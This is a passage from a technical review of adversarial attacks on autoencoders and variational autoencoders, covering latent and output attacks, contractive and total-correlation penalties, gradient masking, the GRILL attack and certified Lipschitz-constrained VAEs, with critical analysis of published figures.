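where λ sets the strength and ∂z/∂x is the Jacobian of the latent code. The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squares of all the entries and also the sum of the squared singular values. The largest singular value can't exceed this norm, so a small penalty does limit the worst-case gain of the encoder near the training images.

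The decoder may cancel the benefit. If a network divides all its codes by 10 and multiplies the decoder's first weights by 10, the penalty falls a hundredfold and the reconstructions stay the same. Designers can prevent this by forcing the decoder to use the encoder's weights.

Denoising training has a similar effect on the whole network. If the noise n is small and has standard deviation σ at each input, then, leaving out the effect of curvature,

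average of ‖f(x+n) − x‖² ≈ ‖f(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J‖²_F.

Training with the last term favors a flat network, but the term measures the sum of the squared singular values, and an attacker needs only one large singular value. For the projection onto 32 dimensions, raising the gain in one direction from 1 to 4 increases the sum from 32 to 47. With σ = 0.1, this adds only 0.15 to the loss, or 3% if the reconstruction error was 5, but it lets an attacker do four times as much damage.

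Sun and colleagues tried a more direct penalty, on the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the input. In their example, the penalty cut a VAE's gradient from 131.874 to 7.356, about 18-fold (they report nearly 12), while the reconstruction error rose only from 2.771 to 2.796. The targeted attack then failed unless the altered input itself looked like the target. They describe the figures as the rate at which the output changes, but their formula contains the gradient of the loss, so 131.874 is not a worst-case gain. Even so, two networks that copied their inputs almost equally well differed greatly in sensitivity, so learning to copy evidently doesn't determine how sensitive a network is.

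This is the only explanation so far that gives a reason to expect smaller gains, but it applies only to autoencoders trained in this way. The plain autoencoders in the 2016 experiments had no contractive or gradient penalty and were still nearly as resistant as the VAEs, so such training can't be what made them look robust.

### An autoencoder in front of a classifier

Two years before those experiments, Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested whether an autoencoder can protect a classifier. They computed adversarial perturbations for four MNIST classifiers and trained autoencoders to turn the attacked digits back into the originals. The autoencoders also learned to leave clean digits unchanged.

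At first this worked well. The classifiers got nearly every attacked digit wrong on their own, but adding an autoencoder cut the error rate to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the autoencoder had been trained on attacks against a different classifier. A denoising autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise did almost as well, with error rates of 4.9% to 11.5% at the better of two noise levels.

Then Gu and Rigazio treated the autoencoder and the classifier as one network and ran a new attack on it. The table gives the average distortion the attacker needed.

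| Classifier | Alone | With an autoencoder in front |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 units per layer | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Fully connected, 200 units per layer | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Built on an autoencoder | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The combined networks were easier to attack than the classifiers alone, with attacks needing 41% to 60% less distortion. The denoising autoencoder had the same weakness. Gu and Rigazio suggest that an autoencoder trained without regard to the labels has more blind spots with respect to those labels.

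The attacker needed a perturbation of length 0.049 with the autoencoder in place and 0.084 without it. If the autoencoder reproduced clean digits perfectly and had a gain of at most 1, the perturbation reaching the classifier would be no longer than 0.049, which is less than the 0.084 needed. So either the autoencoder amplified the perturbation, by a factor of about 1.7 here and 2.5 for the convolutional classifier, or its ordinary reconstruction errors had already moved the digits towards a wrong label. These factors are rough because the figures are averages from an attack that may not find the smallest perturbation. The figures still fit badly with the idea that autoencoders damp whatever an attacker adds.

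Gu and Rigazio concluded that robustness has to be trained into the whole network at once. They extended the contractive penalty to every layer of the classifiers, which raised the distortion needed for an attack by 8% to 27%, but the attacks still succeeded every time. For the network with 200 units per layer, the penalty raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.102, and training with Gaussian noise gave 0.095 or 0.099, depending on where they added the noise.

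### Robust features

Kim and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 with a different explanation. They borrowed the notion of robust features, which are patterns in the input that stay informative when an attacker makes small changes. On this view, classifiers are vulnerable because they also rely on fragile patterns that happen to predict the label. An autoencoder is trained without labels, so its training should not favor those patterns.

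They put a small convolutional autoencoder in front of a standard classifier, once for MNIST and once for CIFAR-10, and computed the attacks through the autoencoder and classifier together. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with attack budgets on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Attack | Budget | Classifier alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 0 | 98.23 | 98.33 |
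| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 20 | 69.94 | 88.98 |
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 80 | 2.16 | 50.24 |
| MNIST, projected gradient descent | 20 | 30.63 | 71.24 |
| MNIST, projected gradient descent | 80 | 0.00 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 0 | 89.67 | 88.32 |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | 5 | 2.58 | 5.14 |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | 10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

The improvement on MNIST was large for weak attacks and small budgets, but it almost disappeared when a strong attack had a large budget. On CIFAR-10 the strong attack left very little accuracy at either budget. The autoencoder also helped against perturbations computed on substitute networks. These gains were larger than those against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 but smaller on MNIST, except against projected gradient descent with a budget of 80, where accuracy in one test rose from 1.11% to 71.90%. Kim and colleagues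 take these results as a sign that the protection doesn't come merely from gradients too weak for the attacker to use, although they concede that smaller gradients may have contributed on MNIST.

They tested their explanation by training an encoder both to classify MNIST digits and to reconstruct them, varying the weight λ of the reconstruction error. Against projected gradient descent with a budget of 20, accuracy was 28.78% without reconstruction, 36.53% with λ = 1 and 39.86% with λ = 4. With a budget of 50, it rose only from 0.02% to 0.51%, and weights above 4 made the overall results worse. This is decent evidence that learning to reconstruct makes a classifier's features somewhat more robust, but it doesn't specifically support their explanation, since an additional task could also make the encoder more robust in other ways.

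All these figures measure a classifier's accuracy. Kim and colleagues never measured how far an attack moves the reconstruction, so their study can't show that autoencoders are robust as regression networks. Their explanation doesn't apply to regression either. An autoencoder may ignore fragile clues to the label, but an attack on the reconstruction doesn't need those clues. It uses the directions to which the encoder responds most strongly, and an autoencoder has to respond to some directions to reconstruct anything.

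## Attacks on variational autoencoders through the latent code

*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) treats it as settled that VAEs are vulnerable, and cites three papers as evidence. Two came from the Campinas group, which had concluded that autoencoders are hard to attack. That group had asked how much distortion an attack needs, while Willetts and colleagues only needed to know that an attacker can make a VAE output a different image, which the third paper showed most clearly.

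### Three ways to change a reconstruction

In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs. To produce sharper images, a VAE-GAN trains the VAE's decoder against a second network that learns to tell real images from reconstructions. The latent codes had 50 numbers for MNIST, 1,024 for SVHN and 2,048 for CelebA.

Kos and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and one of three losses.

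- In the classifier attack, they trained a classifier to read digits from latent codes, then looked for an input whose code it would assign to a chosen wrong digit.
- In the output attack, they made the reconstruction of the altered image match the network's reconstruction of a target image.
- In the latent attack, they made the code of the altered image match the target's code in ℓ2 distance.

To count successes automatically, they re-encoded each attacked reconstruction and classified the new code. An attack succeeded if the label was the target digit. The table shows success rates for the VAE-GAN, averaged over the 90 pairs of original and target digits, and the mean ℓ2 length of the perturbations.

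| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST length | SVHN success | SVHN length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 22% | 3.36 | No effective setting found | 1.77 |
| Output | 84% | 3.68 | 3% | 2.36 |
| Latent | 76% | 2.96 | 51% | 2.80 |

(The MNIST results for the latent attack are identical, to the last digit, to a table that the paper labels as an output attack, so one label is probably wrong. A separate test of the latent attack, with the average code of each digit as the target, gives a similar rate of 78%.)

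The averages combine very different results for different targets. The latent attack turned the digits 1 through 9 into a 0 in 100% of cases, but never produced an 8 when the target was one particular image of an 8. It succeeded in 12% to 100% of cases, depending on the original digit, when the target was the average code of all 8s. Random noise of the same size as the perturbations did not noticeably change the reconstructions.

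The SVHN perturbations were not always subtle. Of 12 attacked images that Kos and colleagues inspected, 11 came out as the target digit, 0. But two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros, and two more could be read as either the original digit or a zero. CelebA has no natural classes, so they judged those attacks by eye and found that most reconstructions resembled the target face.

### Why the verdict differed from that of 2016

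At about the same time, Kos and colleagues concluded that VAEs are vulnerable, and Tabacof and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured an attack's success. Kos and colleagues counted any reconstruction with the target's label, while Tabacof and colleagues measured the distance from one particular image.

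Neither group set a fixed budget for the size of the perturbation. Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 weights for the distortion and looked at the whole curve, whereas Kos and colleagues chose one weight for each MNIST and SVHN attack and reported the success rate at that weight. If two digits are 10 apart, a perturbation of length 2.96 is a distortion of about 0.3 on Tabacof and colleagues' scale. That is well short of replacing the image, but it isn't tiny. The root-mean-square change is 0.105 per pixel, 1.6 to 1.8 times what Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool their two small MNIST classifiers.

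Kos and colleagues give success rates only for the VAE-GAN, whose code is longer than the 20 numbers used in the 2016 MNIST networks. They also used the mean code instead of sampling one at random, although they report that sampling rarely protected the reconstruction from the attack.

The output attack, which had only blurred the picture in 2016, worked well on MNIST and CelebA but almost never on SVHN. One possible reason for the better results is that Kos and colleagues aimed for the network's reconstruction of the target image, which the decoder can produce. Tabacof and colleagues had aimed for the target image itself, which a blurry decoder may be unable to produce.

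One of their results even supports the 2016 comparison. The classifier attack's perturbations fooled the added classifier almost every time, but turned only 22% of the reconstructions into the target digit. Kos and colleagues remark that the classifier is easier to fool than the generative model. Later summaries mostly leave this result out. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the three attacks succeed, and warns against naively favouring generative models as a defence.

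### From a small change to a distant code

When a latent attack succeeds, the encoder is at fault because it has mapped two nearly identical images to distant codes. The decoder is working as it should. Suppose the images are 0.5 apart and their codes are 4 apart, so the encoder has a gain of 8. If the decoder's output moves by 2 for each unit of change in the code, the reconstructions are 8 apart and the whole network has a gain of 16.

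Willetts and colleagues explain why training permits this. If the encoder adds almost no noise, the decoder can act as a lookup table in which neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images. The reconstruction error stays low as long as each training image's code decodes to that image. Noise in the code discourages this, because the decoder must then output roughly the same image for every code the encoder is likely to draw for a given image. If the encoder's distributions for different images overlap, the decoder can reconstruct those images well only if they are similar.

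A related explanation is that the encoder's distribution doesn't match the prior. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (Khan and Storkey, 2023) attributes this mismatch to conflicting pressures in training. The reconstruction error favours narrow distributions that keep images apart, while the prior term pushes the codes as a whole towards a smooth Gaussian distribution. The compromise leaves regions with few training codes. Nothing in training determines what the decoder outputs there, so an attacker who pushes a code into such a region can get almost any output.

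This explains ruined reconstructions better than successful forgeries. A targeted latent attack moves the code towards that of a real image, where the decoder has had plenty of training. In one plot, Kos and colleagues found that the codes of digits attacked to look like 0 gathered around the real codes for 0 and 6 rather than in empty space. Such plots distort distances by squeezing many dimensions into two, so this is weak evidence. For a targeted attack, the steepness of the encoder matters more than the gaps.

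Khan and Storkey also describe that steepness geometrically. They measure how far a small perturbation η moves the code by ηᵀGη, the expected squared distance, where

G = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ,

and Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the encoder's means and standard deviations. Geometers call G a pullback metric, because it carries distances between codes back to the images. Under an ℓ2 budget the best perturbation follows the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. This is the ℓ2 solution of Balda and colleagues applied to the encoder alone, with an extra term for the noise. One step in this direction hardly changed the appearance of digits, clothes and faces, but it greatly changed their reconstructions.

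An attack on the encoder alone may use up its limited perturbation on changes to the latent code that don't affect the decoder's output. Khan and Storkey therefore also considered a version that includes the decoder's Jacobian, which amounts to using the Jacobian of the whole network.

They propose the largest eigenvalue of G as a robustness score, which is sensible because it is the square of the encoder's worst-case gain. Their second score, the entropy of the eigenvalues, is harder to interpret. For eigenvalues that add up to 1, entropy is highest when the encoder is equally sensitive in all directions, but they read a low entropy as a sign of equal sensitivity. For example, two eigenvalues of 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, while eigenvalues of 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.

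### r-robustness and the safe margin around an input

A VAE's output is partly random, so it can move even without an attack. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, define robustness in terms of probability. A network is r-robust to a perturbation η if

P( ‖f(x+η) − f(x)‖ ≤ r ) > P( ‖f(x+η) − f(x)‖ > r ).

A network is r-robust to a perturbation if its output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of a reference output. For a VAE, the reference is the reconstruction from the original image's mean code. If 70 out of 100 random reconstructions of the altered image lie within a distance of 4 from this reference, the VAE is 4-robust to that perturbation.

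The margin R is the length below which every perturbation meets this condition. For small perturbations, Camuto and colleagues derive the lower bound

R ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J_enc‖_F.

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation among the latent numbers, J_enc is the Jacobian of the encoder's means, and p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r without an attack. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

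The proof first bounds how far the code can shift before p falls to one half. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the good codes from the bad ones and is perpendicular to the direction in which the encoder adds the least noise. If p = 0.9 and σ_min = 0.5, the boundary is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 from the mean code, and a shift of 0.64 puts half the random codes on the wrong side. The proof then converts this shift into a change in the image. If the Frobenius norm of J_enc is 2, an image perturbation must be at least 0.64 / 2 = 0.32 long to cause that shift, so the margin is at least 0.32.

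More noise in the encoder raises the margin and a steeper encoder lowers it. The decoder doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects p, because a steep decoder turns the noise in the code into large differences between reconstructions. For small noise, Camuto and colleagues relate r to the decoder by

r > √( 2 Σ σᵢ² ‖dᵢ‖² ),

where dᵢ is the i-th column of the decoder's Jacobian. With 20 latent numbers, standard deviations of 0.5 and columns of length 1, the right-hand side is 3.2. Doubling the decoder's steepness doubles it to 6.3. They call the condition necessary, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. A single output that varies with a standard deviation of 1 stays within 0.7 of its mean more than half the time, although the formula asks for 1.41.

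More noise therefore helps only up to a point. If it makes the reconstructions so variable that p drops below one half, the network isn't r-robust even to an unaltered image.

The protection a margin offers depends on r. Several of the MNIST tests used r = 4, the distance between two images when 16 pixels switch from black to white. The guarantee also allows nearly half the reconstructions to fall outside that distance. The bound is exact only while the encoder behaves linearly, so it does not certify robustness to perturbations of arbitrary size. It also assumes that the attacker changes the encoder's means but not its standard deviations. When Camuto and colleagues attacked both, most of the damage came through the means.

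They tested the theory with an untargeted output attack. They call the attack new, but Balda and colleagues had already attacked autoencoders this way. Inputs with larger margins suffered less damage. Adding a constant of up to 1 to the encoder's standard deviations also widened the margin. Directly penalising the encoder's Jacobian made the network worse at generating images, so they did not pursue it.

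### Stronger penalties and several layers of codes

A simple way to make the encoder noisier is to multiply the prior term in a VAE's loss by a number β greater than 1. Researchers developed this β-VAE to obtain disentangled codes, in which each latent number controls one recognisable feature, such as hair colour. As β grows, the encoder's distribution for every image approaches the prior. Camuto and colleagues found that networks with larger β had wider margins and withstood attacks better. They write in the main text that the encoder's Jacobian shrinks as β rises, as the theory predicts, but in the appendix captions they write that it grows. The captions are presumably wrong, because they also describe the result as support for the theory.

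Khan and Storkey trained 50 networks on each of two data sets, with β between 0.01 and 10, and found that a larger β lowered the largest eigenvalue of G. They also compared how far equal step sizes moved the code. However, their formula multiplies the step by the eigenvalue, so networks with larger eigenvalues would receive larger perturbations and look less robust than they are.

The drawback of a large β is that the code carries less information. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021) gives figures for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The negative log-likelihood measures how poorly the network models test images, so lower is better. The divergence from the prior limits how much the code can convey about an image.

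| β | Divergence from the prior | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 233.9 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 235.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 239.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 250.6 |

To lose less quality, Willetts and colleagues penalised only the total correlation, which measures how strongly the latent numbers depend on one another across the data set. This made targeted latent attacks harder, though very high penalties often reversed part of the gain. The penalty also blurred the pictures, but less than a β-VAE does.

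They then applied the penalty to hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of latent codes and usually reconstruct images more accurately. The penalty didn't help when the decoder read only the lowest layer, possibly because the attacker then had to control only that layer. It worked when the decoder read all the layers, a design they named the Seatbelt-VAE. With four layers and a strong penalty, the Seatbelt-VAE kept facial details that the single-layer version lost.

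On pictures of chairs and faces, the strongest penalties raised the attacker's final loss by a factor of about ten million. The loss is a divergence between codes, and its scale differs from network to network, so we can infer little about the images from this increase. The negative log-likelihood of the target image, which measures how badly the attacked output matches it, only doubled.

Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latent codes and measured their accuracy before and after an attack on the VAE.

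| Network | SVHN before | SVHN after | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| Single layer with penalty | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

Under attack, the Seatbelt-VAE lost far less accuracy than the ordinary VAE, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9 points lower before the attack. The attacker tried to match the latent code of another image and did not attack the classifier directly. Gu and Rigazio's experiments suggest that attacking the VAE and the classifier together could do more damage.

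### Attacks on β-VAEs and a deep hierarchy

Kuzina and colleagues were more sceptical of these defences. They made 500 targeted and 300 untargeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST images for each β-VAE, with perturbations of size at most 1. As β rose, the attacked codes stayed closer to the original ones, which would suggest greater robustness. But the reconstructions still resembled the target more than the original, and the altered inputs still looked like the originals.

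Part of this mismatch may come from the measure of distance between codes, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. It divides the gap between two means by the encoder's variance, so a noisier encoder makes the same gap look smaller even if the decoder's output changes just as much.

Their finding also doesn't contradict the wider margins that Camuto and colleagues measured. If a larger β widens the margin from 0.3 to 0.6, the network becomes harder to attack, but a perturbation of length 1 can still succeed. The two groups used different networks, data sets and measures of damage, so their results don't show how much protection a given β provides in general.

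Kuzina and colleagues next attacked NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE that generates high-quality faces. They matched only the codes in the top layers, assuming that these control the overall appearance and the lower ones add detail. The attacks used 15 original faces and three targets. The table gives the average structural similarity between images, from 0 to 1 (identical).

| Top layers attacked | Altered and original input | Attacked and original reconstruction | Attacked and target reconstruction |
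|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

With one, two or four layers, the output took on the target's hairstyle, smile and face direction, while the input hardly changed. With eight layers, the output remained slightly closer to the original than to the target. Forty-five attacks is a small sample, and the similarity of 0.51 would be easier to interpret if Kuzina and colleagues had reported the similarity between reconstructions of unrelated faces. Still, a fall to 0.25 is large when the inputs have a similarity of 0.99.

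This is good evidence that depth alone doesn't protect a VAE, but it isn't a test of the Seatbelt-VAE, because NVAE had no total-correlation penalty. Willetts and colleagues had found that depth without the penalty added little. A defender might be able to filter out the attacked faces, because a score that others had proposed for detecting unusual images was always higher for them than for real faces.

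### Changing the code itself

In all these attacks, the attacker alters an image, and the encoder then produces the harmful code. Kos and colleagues imagine a sender who compresses a picture of a kitten with a VAE and transmits only the code. An attacker who has supplied a slightly altered picture can make the recipient's decoder show a request for money without tampering with the transmission. They did not test a working compression system, and their networks handled only small images.

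Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, study an attacker who intercepts the code and changes it on the way. This attacker needs access to the code and has to be able to see what the decoder outputs for any code, but doesn't need to influence the original image. The problem becomes

maximise ‖d(z + δ) − d(z)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where z is the code, d is the decoder and δ is the change. The encoder plays no part, so a VAE with a perfectly smooth encoder could still fail. Lu and Chen used projected gradient descent on VAEs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, and the decoded images became steadily worse as ε grew.

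A limit ε on the change in a latent code has no visual meaning, because people don't see the code. Its effect also depends on the scale of the code, which a designer can change without affecting the reconstructions. Lu and Chen report that deterministic autoencoders were more robust to such changes than VAEs. This is surprising, because a VAE's decoder trains on noisy codes. However, a comparison at equal ε is fair only if the codes of both networks have the same spread. The result also doesn't conflict with Camuto and colleagues' finding that noise protects VAEs, because their margin concerns changes to the image rather than the code.

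## How a failed attack can be mistaken for robustness

When an attacker finds no damaging perturbation, either none exists within the budget or the attacker missed it. In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues' output attack only blurred the picture, but it probably missed a damaging perturbation, because similar attacks on similar networks worked soon afterwards. Showing that none exists requires a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget, not just failed attacks.

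### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

The error caused by any perturbation an attacker finds within the budget is a lower bound on the worst-case error. A certificate proves an upper bound, which no perturbation within that budget can exceed. The true worst-case error lies between the two.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two layers. The first layer triples the first number and leaves the second alone, and the second layer doubles the second number and leaves the first alone. The network therefore multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 2. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.3.

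An attacker who tries only the second input moves the output by 0.2. A simple certificate multiplies the largest gains of the two layers, 3 × 2 = 6, and proves that the output can't move by more than 0.6. This bound is twice the true maximum of 0.3, because the layers apply their largest gains to different numbers and no perturbation is multiplied by both.

This network is unsafe for an application that tolerates a shift of 0.25, but the attack has not revealed that. It is safe for one that tolerates 0.5, although the certificate is too loose to prove it. The gap between the attack's result and the certified bound tends to widen with depth. If the bound becomes too high by a further factor of 2 at each of ten layers, it ends up about 1,000 times too high.

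The experiments that made autoencoders look robust produced only lower bounds.

### Weak gradients in defences for classifiers

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that failed attacks can make a weak defence look robust. They examined nine classifier defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed that they withstood white-box attacks but offered no certificates. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, where damaging perturbations exist but the attacker's gradient is missing, wrong or too small to help find them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the conditions the inventors had set. Four of the defences, tested on their own, had 0% accuracy under attack.

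"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. It may contain a step that has no usable derivative, it may add randomness so that each gradient reflects only one random draw, or it may feed a network's output back into it many times, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. An attacker can get round each of these. For example, if a defence first passes the image through a step that roughly copies it, the attacker can run that step normally but treat it as an exact copy when computing the gradient. This method should also work on many autoencoders placed in front of a classifier.

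Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has stalled. In terms of regression, they are:

- a single step does more damage than many small steps;
- a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one;
- random search finds worse perturbations than the gradient does;
- a much larger budget does not increase the damage;
- the attack fails even with an unlimited budget.

The last sign casts doubt on the score of 95 that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reported for the latent attack on DRAW with 16 steps and attention. With no limit on the distortion, an attacker can fade the original image into the target, which would score 50 against a network that copies its input. The latent attack probably did much worse than this fade would have, so its score is better evidence that the attack was weak than that DRAW is robust. Vanishing gradients are a plausible cause, since DRAW passes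 its results from step to step, but the latent code of a 16-step network may instead be hard to match.

### How small singular values can stall an attack

The defences of 2018 masked gradients because of their design. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues argue that ordinary autoencoders can mask gradients without any defence. Backpropagation starts at the output and multiplies the gradient by the transposed weight matrix of each layer in turn. A matrix with a singular value near zero nearly deletes the part of the gradient in the corresponding direction. After several such layers, little of the gradient may be left to guide the attacker.

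A chain of two layers with one number each shows the effect. The first layer doubles its input, so a perturbation η changes the hidden number h by 2η. The second layer multiplies h by 0.001, so the gradient of the output with respect to the input is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002. If each step of the attack changes the input by 0.01 times the gradient, or 0.00002, then 1,000 steps use only 0.02 of a budget of 0.1.

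If the second layer were linear, the full budget would move the output by only 0.0002, and the tiny gradient would correctly indicate a robust network. The attack's failure is misleading only if the network is steeper further away. Suppose another unit in the second layer switches on when h has risen by 0.1, and raises the slope from 0.001 to about 50. The full budget would then change h by 0.2 and the output by about 5. But after 1,000 steps, h has moved by only 0.04 and the output by 0.00004, so the attacker sees no sign of the steep part. An attack on h itself has a gradient of 2 and uses up the budget in five steps.

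A small gradient doesn't stall every attack. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would reach the steep part of this chain in one step. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a uniformly smaller gradient would not slow it much until the values became extremely small. With many inputs, though, the layers can shrink the gradient far more in some directions than in others, and Adam can't recover a direction that has almost disappeared.

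### The GRILL objective

To keep the search moving, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues combine the change in the output with the changes inside the network. For a network of n layers, their attack, GRILL, maximises

δ* · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁),

where δ* is the distance between the attacked and the original output, and δₖ is the corresponding distance after layer k. If S stands for the sum in brackets, the gradient is

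S · ∇δ* + δ* · ∇S.

When ∇δ* has almost vanished, the gradients of the earlier layers in ∇S still give the attacker a direction.

The product also keeps the output relevant, because it depends on the relative change in each factor. Suppose δ* is 0.01 and S is 10, and the attacker can either raise δ* by 0.005 or raise S by 1. With the sum δ* + S, changing the hidden layers increases the objective 200 times as much as changing the output. With the product, raising δ* increases the objective by 50% and raising S by only 10%, so the attacker works on the output. If the attacker could raise δ* by at most 0.00001, or 0.1%, changing the hidden layers would increase the product more, until larger changes to the output became possible.

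At the start, δ* and S are both zero, and so is the product's gradient. GRILL therefore begins with a little random noise, as Balda and colleagues did for the squared error.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues report that GRILL did more damage than a plain sum, especially on NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE. But their sum includes only the hidden layers and omits the output, so the comparison shows that the output term helps. It doesn't show that multiplying is better than adding.

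### How much more damage GRILL found

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested five autoencoders: NVAE, a β-VAE, a TC-VAE (which penalises total correlation), a masked autoencoder (which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image), and DiffAE (whose decoder builds the image by removing noise step by step). For each network they computed universal perturbations under an ℓ∞ budget, and they measured the ℓ2 change in the output over 2,000 images for each version of each attack. They then repeated the test with a defence that moves the latent code towards more probable values, and let the attacker take this defence into account.

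The table shows how far GRILL's damage exceeded that of the strongest earlier attack they tried.

| Network | Budget | Earlier attacks tried | Gain, no defence | Gain, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.04–0.07 | Output and latent | Little or none | Up to 78% |
| TC-VAE | 0.04–0.07 | Output and latent | Up to 13% | Up to 35% |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.05–0.09 | Output and latent | Little or none | None |
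| NVAE | 0.025–0.05 | Latent only | 38–57% | Up to 102% |
| DiffAE | 0.21–0.30 | Latent only | 14–16% | Up to 15% |

The pattern roughly fits their explanation. NVAE has near-zero singular values in many layers, and DiffAE has them in the last layer of its encoder. The other three networks are only mildly ill-conditioned.

But part of the larger gains on NVAE and DiffAE may come from weaker competing attacks. Running these models' decoders takes a lot of compute, so Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used only the encoders to compute attacks on them and did not try the output attack. (In these two cases, δ* was presumably the change in the latent code.) The output attack had beaten the latent attack on DRAW by a wide margin in 2018, so it might have closed some of the gap here too.

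They also show that GRILL's gradients were larger and less concentrated near zero than those of the earlier attacks. This is weaker evidence than the damage GRILL caused, because multiplying an objective by 1,000 also makes its gradients 1,000 times larger without helping an optimiser like Adam.

Some of the budgets are large. The smallest budget for DiffAE, 0.21, lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 54 of 255 levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, or 27 if they run from −1 to 1. Choi and colleagues' tests allowed 8. The NVAE result is more worrying for a defender because its budgets are much smaller, about 6 to 13 levels if pixels run from 0 to 1.

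A gain of 57% means that GRILL moves the output by 15.7 for every 10 that an earlier attack moved it. The earlier attack therefore made NVAE look more robust than it is, and GRILL may do the same, since its result is also only a lower bound on how far the output can be moved. The study compares attacks and includes no colourisation, steering or forecasting networks, so it can't show whether autoencoders are more or less robust than other regression networks.

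### VAEs with a limit on their steepness

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, cite the broken defences of 2018 as a reason to want proofs for VAEs. They limit the Lipschitz constant of the encoder and of the decoder. This constant is the smallest number M for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ M · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs, so it is the largest gain the network has anywhere.

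Barrett and colleagues keep the Lipschitz constant of an L-layer network at M by adjusting every weight matrix during training so that it stretches no direction, then multiplying each layer's output by the L-th root of M. With three layers and M = 5, each layer can stretch its input by a factor of up to 1.71. The adjusted matrices have equal singular values, which should also remove one cause of vanishing gradients and make attacks on these networks more informative.

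They use the r-robustness of Camuto and colleagues, but the attacked reconstruction must stay within r of the original one with a chosen probability q. If the encoder always adds the same amount of noise, every perturbation shorter than

R = √( (1 − q)(r/a)² − 4s² ) / b

meets this condition, where a and b are the Lipschitz constants of the decoder and the encoder, and s is the length of the list of the encoder's standard deviations. (They also derive a second bound and use whichever is larger.) Unlike the earlier margin, this one doesn't assume that the encoder is linear or that its noise stays the same under attack, since a more general version covers changing noise. A designer can also choose the margin before training.

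The formula gives small margins. In one of the MNIST experiments, r was 8, q was 0.5 and s was 0.1. If a and b are both 5, R is 0.22, a root-mean-square change of about 2 out of 255 levels per pixel. If a and b are both 10, R falls to 0.053. A shift of 8 is also generous, since two different MNIST digits are often only about 10 apart.

Barrett and colleagues tested VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The encoders and decoders had three fully connected layers, with 512 units per hidden layer and 10 latent dimensions. The margins they estimated with untargeted output attacks were always larger than the certified margins, as they should be, and often much larger. On average, the constrained VAEs also withstood these attacks better than an ordinary VAE.

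The drawback is poorer reconstruction, which worsened as the margins grew. Constants below about 5 harmed reconstruction too much, and networks with constants above about 10 were no more robust than ordinary VAEs. Even within this range, the certificate only limits the overall gain to the product of the two constants, which is 25 to 100. The true gain may be far lower, but the proven limit is far above the gain of 1 that a network needs to copy its input.

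### Proofs for every input in a region

A solver can sometimes find the worst case almost exactly. *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, by Böing, Roy and colleagues, translates an autoencoder into a logical formula. Each neuron becomes an equation, with an if-then-else rule for units that output zero when their input is negative. Further conditions confine the input to a chosen region and require some output to differ from its input by more than a threshold. The solver then either finds an input that satisfies the formula or proves that none exists.

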